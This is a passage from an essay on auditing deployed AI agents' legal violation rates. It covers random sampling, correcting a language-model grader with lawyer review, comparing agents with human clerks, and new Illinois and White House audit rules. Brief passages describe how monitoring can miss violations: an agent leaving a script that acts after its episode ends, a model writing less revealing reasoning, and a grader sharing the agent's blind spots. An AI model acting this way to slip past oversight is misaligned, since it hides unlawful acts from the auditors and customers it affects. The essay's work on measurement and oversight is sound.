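The auditor next draws episodes at random from a complete list. The auditor can check the list against billing records. If customers paid for a million episodes and the list contains 940,000, the developer has to explain the difference.

Oversampling risky episodes makes sense as long as the auditor knows the weights. If 100,000 of the million episodes let the agent make payments, contact outsiders or handle personal data, the auditor could draw 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 900,000. Each sampled episode is then weighted by the number of episodes it represents, which is 20 for risky episodes and 180 for ordinary ones.

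Lawyers would need a long time to read 10,000 logs, so an automated grader, usually a language model, reads them all first. The lawyers then read every episode it flags and a random sample of those it passes. The following example uses 10,000 equally weighted episodes to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Episodes | Read by lawyers | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 300 | 300 | 120 | 120 |
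| Not flagged | 9,700 | 1,000 | 5 | 48.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,300 | 125 | 168.5 |

Each of the 5 violations found among the 1,000 unflagged episodes represents 9.7 episodes, so the estimated rate is (120 + 5 × 9.7) / 10,000, or about 1.7%. A developer that published the grader's flags would report 3%, which is too high because 180 of the 300 flags were wrong. Counting only the confirmed flags would give 1.2%, which leaves out the violations the grader missed.

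Most of the uncertainty comes from those five violations. Finding five in 1,000 is consistent with a true violation rate of about 0.16% to 1.16% among unflagged episodes, which puts the overall rate at roughly 1.4% to 2.3%. The 10,000 episodes are also a sample, and allowing for that widens the range to about 1.3% to 2.4%.

The grader is still useful. If lawyers read 1,300 random episodes without it, the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.5, and they would have to read about 2,800 to match the two-stage design.

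With the unequal weights above, the lawyers need to spend a good share of their time on ordinary episodes. If they read one in ten of the ordinary episodes that the grader passed, each violation they find there adds almost 0.2 points to the rate.

### Correcting the grader's results

A developer that publishes a rate every month will want to reuse lawyers' earlier readings instead of paying for new ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies how to do this when a language model judges whether answers are correct. The algebra is the same when the model judges whether a violation occurred.

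People first label a *calibration set*, a group of cases that the grader also judges. The researchers estimate the grader's detection rate d and specificity s from this set and put them into the Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrects a recorded rate for known errors. They also calculate a confidence interval that allows for errors in d and s, which many published evaluations leave out. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it uses this variance:

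[R(1 − R)/n + (1 − p)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + p² × d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d + s − 1)²

Here R is the share of the n episodes that the grader flags, p is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of compliant and violating episodes in the calibration set.

When violations are rare, the second term matters most. The grader in the example detects about 71% of violations and wrongly flags 1.8% of compliant episodes. With 200 violating and 200 compliant episodes in the calibration set, the margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.7% violation rate. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels gives about eight compliant episodes for every violating one here. With the same 400 labels, that split lowers the margin only to 2.1 points.

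In simulations with a grader that had a detection rate of 90% and a specificity of 70%, confidence intervals based on the grader's raw results almost never contained the true value, except at a few values where the errors happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The correction also reduced the average bias for all six models tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The corrected intervals there were still wide, at 18 to 27 percentage points from end to end.

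Lee and colleagues also asked when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than people who label the same number of random cases. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena did, although one, GPT-4.1-mini, met the condition on another benchmark. A grader has to be more accurate to meet it when violations are rare. By their formula, at a true rate of 1.7%, a grader that is equally accurate on violating and compliant episodes would have to be right more than 98% of the time. The two-stage design does better with a much weaker grader because the lawyers remove its false positives directly.

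The Rogan–Gladen formula assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the calibration set and the new data, but it doesn't assume that violations are equally common in both. A developer that reused the lawyers' results, counting 40% of flagged episodes and 0.5% of unflagged ones as violations, would need both the error rates and the violation rate to stay the same. If the true violation rate doubled from 1.7% to 3.4% and the grader's accuracy did not change, the grader would flag about 4.2% of episodes. The reused percentages would then give an estimate of 2.1%, while the formula would give the correct 3.4%. Having lawyers read new episodes each month avoids both assumptions.

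The assumption of constant error rates is doubtful when a developer compares two models. The reporting checklist in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) requires evaluators to justify using one calibration set for several models. According to the same paper, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead when two are nearly tied.

For example, model A violates the law in 2.0% of episodes and model B in 2.2%. The grader wrongly flags 1% of compliant episodes for both, but catches 70% of A's violations and only 50% of B's, perhaps because B writes less revealing reasoning. An analyst who assumes a detection rate of 60% for both will estimate violation rates of 2.3% for A and 1.8% for B, and wrongly conclude that B is more compliant. The grader therefore needs to be calibrated separately for each model and each new version of a model.

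### When lawyers disagree

All of these corrections assume the human label is correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements, and leave models of disagreement to future work. People disagree about legal questions often enough that the auditor has to plan for it.

Two lawyers could read each log separately, without knowing whether the grader flagged it, and a third could decide the cases on which they disagree. The auditor should publish how often they disagreed. In the example, the first two lawyers might have agreed on 90 of the 120 confirmed violations, leaving the third to decide the other 30. They might also have split on 40 of the 180 flagged episodes that were not confirmed, which the third lawyer then cleared. Flagged episodes would then contribute 0.9 points to the violation rate if only unanimous findings count, 1.2 points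 if a majority is enough and 1.6 points if one lawyer's opinion is enough, and reading more logs would not narrow that range.

Mistakes about unflagged episodes matter even more. If a lawyer wrongly sees a violation in three of every 1,000 lawful logs, three of the five violations found among these episodes could be false, and removing them would lower the estimate from 1.7% to 1.4%. The auditor should therefore have several lawyers re-examine every violation found among unflagged episodes.

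### What the log does not show

Even a perfect reader of logs will miss some violations, because whether an act is lawful can depend on facts recorded elsewhere. A log may show that an agent copied a photograph, but not whether the customer had a licence for it. If the agents of two competing shops agree on prices through a shared website, neither log may contain enough evidence of the agreement. Payments that look lawful individually may together be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold. An agent can also leave behind a script that does something unlawful after the episode ends.

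The auditor can look for such cases by collecting outside records, such as contracts, bank statements and recipients' emails, for a random subsample. If the auditor finds six violations in 300 episodes using the logs alone, and nine after adding the outside records, the log-based rate should be multiplied by about 1.5. A factor based on so few cases is very uncertain, but publishing it is better than assuming that the logs are complete.

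### The comparison with people

O'Keefe and colleagues observe that society does not generally expect perfect compliance with every law. A more natural standard for an AI agent than zero violations is therefore the violation rate of the people who would otherwise do the work. The rates that inspectorates publish do not measure this. Poland's 32%, for example, is the share of inspected firms with illegal employment, not the share of tasks in which someone broke the law.

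A fair comparison uses the same tasks, rules and graders for the AI agent and human staff. A company could assign incoming refund requests at random to its staff and to an agent. Otherwise, managers might give the difficult cases to people, and customers might ask a program for things they would not ask a clerk. The lawyers grading the requests should not know who handled each one, so someone has to remove names and obvious differences in style. Detecting a difference between violation rates of 1.0% and 1.5% with 80% probability would take about 7,700 requests in each group, even if the lawyers made no mistakes.

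The two groups also need equally complete records. An agent's log can include every file it opened and every message it drafted, while a clerk may leave only an email and a database entry. If both break the law in 2% of tasks, but the records reveal 90% of the agent's violations and only 30% of the clerk's, the recorded rates are 1.8% and 0.6%, and the agent wrongly appears to break the law three times as often.

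The auditor could record the clerks' screens, but people who know they are being recorded may behave better than usual. The auditor could instead grade both groups only on the kinds of records both leave, such as messages sent, payments made and files changed. In the example, the recorded rates would then be equal if those records revealed 30% of violations in each group. The auditor can report separately what the agent's full log adds. The chain of thought belongs in that separate figure because it makes the agent's intent easier to establish, and there is no comparable record of a clerk's reasoning.

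Supervision should also match actual practice. If a manager approves every large refund by a clerk but the agent pays refunds on its own, the comparison reflects the difference in supervision as well as the difference between clerk and agent. The company may want to measure this combined effect, but the published result should state that supervision differed.

### Copies, versions and severity

Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistake, while people in the same job make partly different ones. If 1,000 clerks each independently have a 5% chance of misreading a new rule, about 50 will misread it, and the number will almost certainly be between 30 and 70. If one model does the work of all 1,000 and has a 5% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 95% chance of no misreadings and a 5% chance of 1,000. The expected number is still 50, but the outcome varies far more.

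Repetition does not bias the rate for a given month if the auditor draws individual episodes at random. But it makes that month's rate a poor guide to the next month's, when a new rule or a new kind of customer may trigger a different error. Repetition also makes the estimate less precise when the auditor samples whole customers or repeats the same tasks. With 50 episodes from each of 200 customers and a correlation of 0.1 between episodes from the same customer, the variance is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, times that of independent episodes, so the 10,000 episodes are about as informative as 1,700 independent ones.

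The auditor should therefore group violations by cause. If 100 of 125 confirmed violations come from one misunderstanding about customer consent, a single correction could remove most of them. If the grader runs on the same model as the agent, it can make the same mistake and pass the episodes it should flag. This is another reason for lawyers to read unflagged logs.

A compliance rate applies to one version of a model with particular instructions and tools. If a developer replaces the model in July, an annual average describes neither version. Each log should carry a version label, and the auditor should estimate a separate rate for each version in wide use. Running both versions on the same stored tasks can quickly show whether behavior has changed, but estimating the rate in actual use still requires a new random sample.

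A single rate also gives a missing disclosure notice the same weight as a theft. The auditor can set severity classes in advance and publish a rate for each. The most serious violations are usually too rare for a random sample of 10,000 episodes to catch. Finding them requires a monitor that checks every episode and people who investigate every alarm. This produces a minimum count of violations rather than an estimate of their prevalence.

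### Private conversations

Customers give agents medical records, contracts and details of family disputes, and some will not want lawyers to read them. Removing names helps, but it can also remove the fact that makes an act unlawful, such as whose medical record the agent sent to whom. Having lawyers review the material on the developer's premises, without copying it, protects customers better and leaves the evidence intact.

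Customers who opt out cause the same problem as taxpayers who ignore an audit letter. If the auditor cannot see 20% of episodes and violations are three times as common there, the overall rate is about 2.4%, not the 1.7% found in the rest. An automated grader could run inside the customer's own system and send back only the number of flags. But unless people also read some episodes from those systems, the auditor would have to assume that the grader makes the same errors there as elsewhere.

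### Who should do the audit

The auditor needs access to the full list of episodes, control over the random draw and no reason to please the developer. The Gujarat experiment, which studied auditors in a system where factories chose and paid them, showed how much the last condition matters. Two recent American initiatives provide for outside audits of AI developers, one by law and one by voluntary agreement.

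Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, and it goes further than those two by requiring an annual independent audit. The audits start in 2028 and apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

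The audit covers the developer's compliance with one section of the act, which requires a published framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied, and describe any material deviations, the developer's internal controls and the audit's methods. An agent that cheated thousands of customers out of $50 each would normally be outside the audit's scope.

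The auditor independence rules in the law the Illinois General Assembly passed are sensible but incomplete. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year. The law does not provide for random assignment of auditors or for a second auditor to re-check a sample of the work, both of which were part of the Gujarat reform.

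President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company commits to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee (text quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the outside auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies will meet to set standards (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

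| | Illinois act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Who selects the auditor | The developer | No common auditor |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the section on catastrophic-risk frameworks | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work |
| Random sample of episodes | Not required | Not required |
| Estimate of the violation rate | Not required | Not required |
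| Who sees the results | The public, with redactions | A committee of the board |

Neither would produce an estimate of prevalence as it stands. Illinois developers must also report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours, and from 2029 a state agency will publish combined information about them. That will give a count of the most serious cases, but not the number of episodes needed to calculate a rate.

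Both could still contribute to an estimate. An auditor checking whether monitoring works as the accord intends could plant known violations among ordinary episodes and measure what share the monitor catches. If the auditor also measured false positives and the company published how many episodes the monitor flags, anyone could apply the Rogan–Gladen formula. Illinois requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so if the developer committed in that framework to sampling episodes and publishing a violation rate, the annual audit would have to check whether it had done so.

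Cost is not a strong objection to requiring such an estimate. If two lawyers each spend half an hour on each of 1,300 logs, they work 1,300 hours in total, less than one lawyer's working year.
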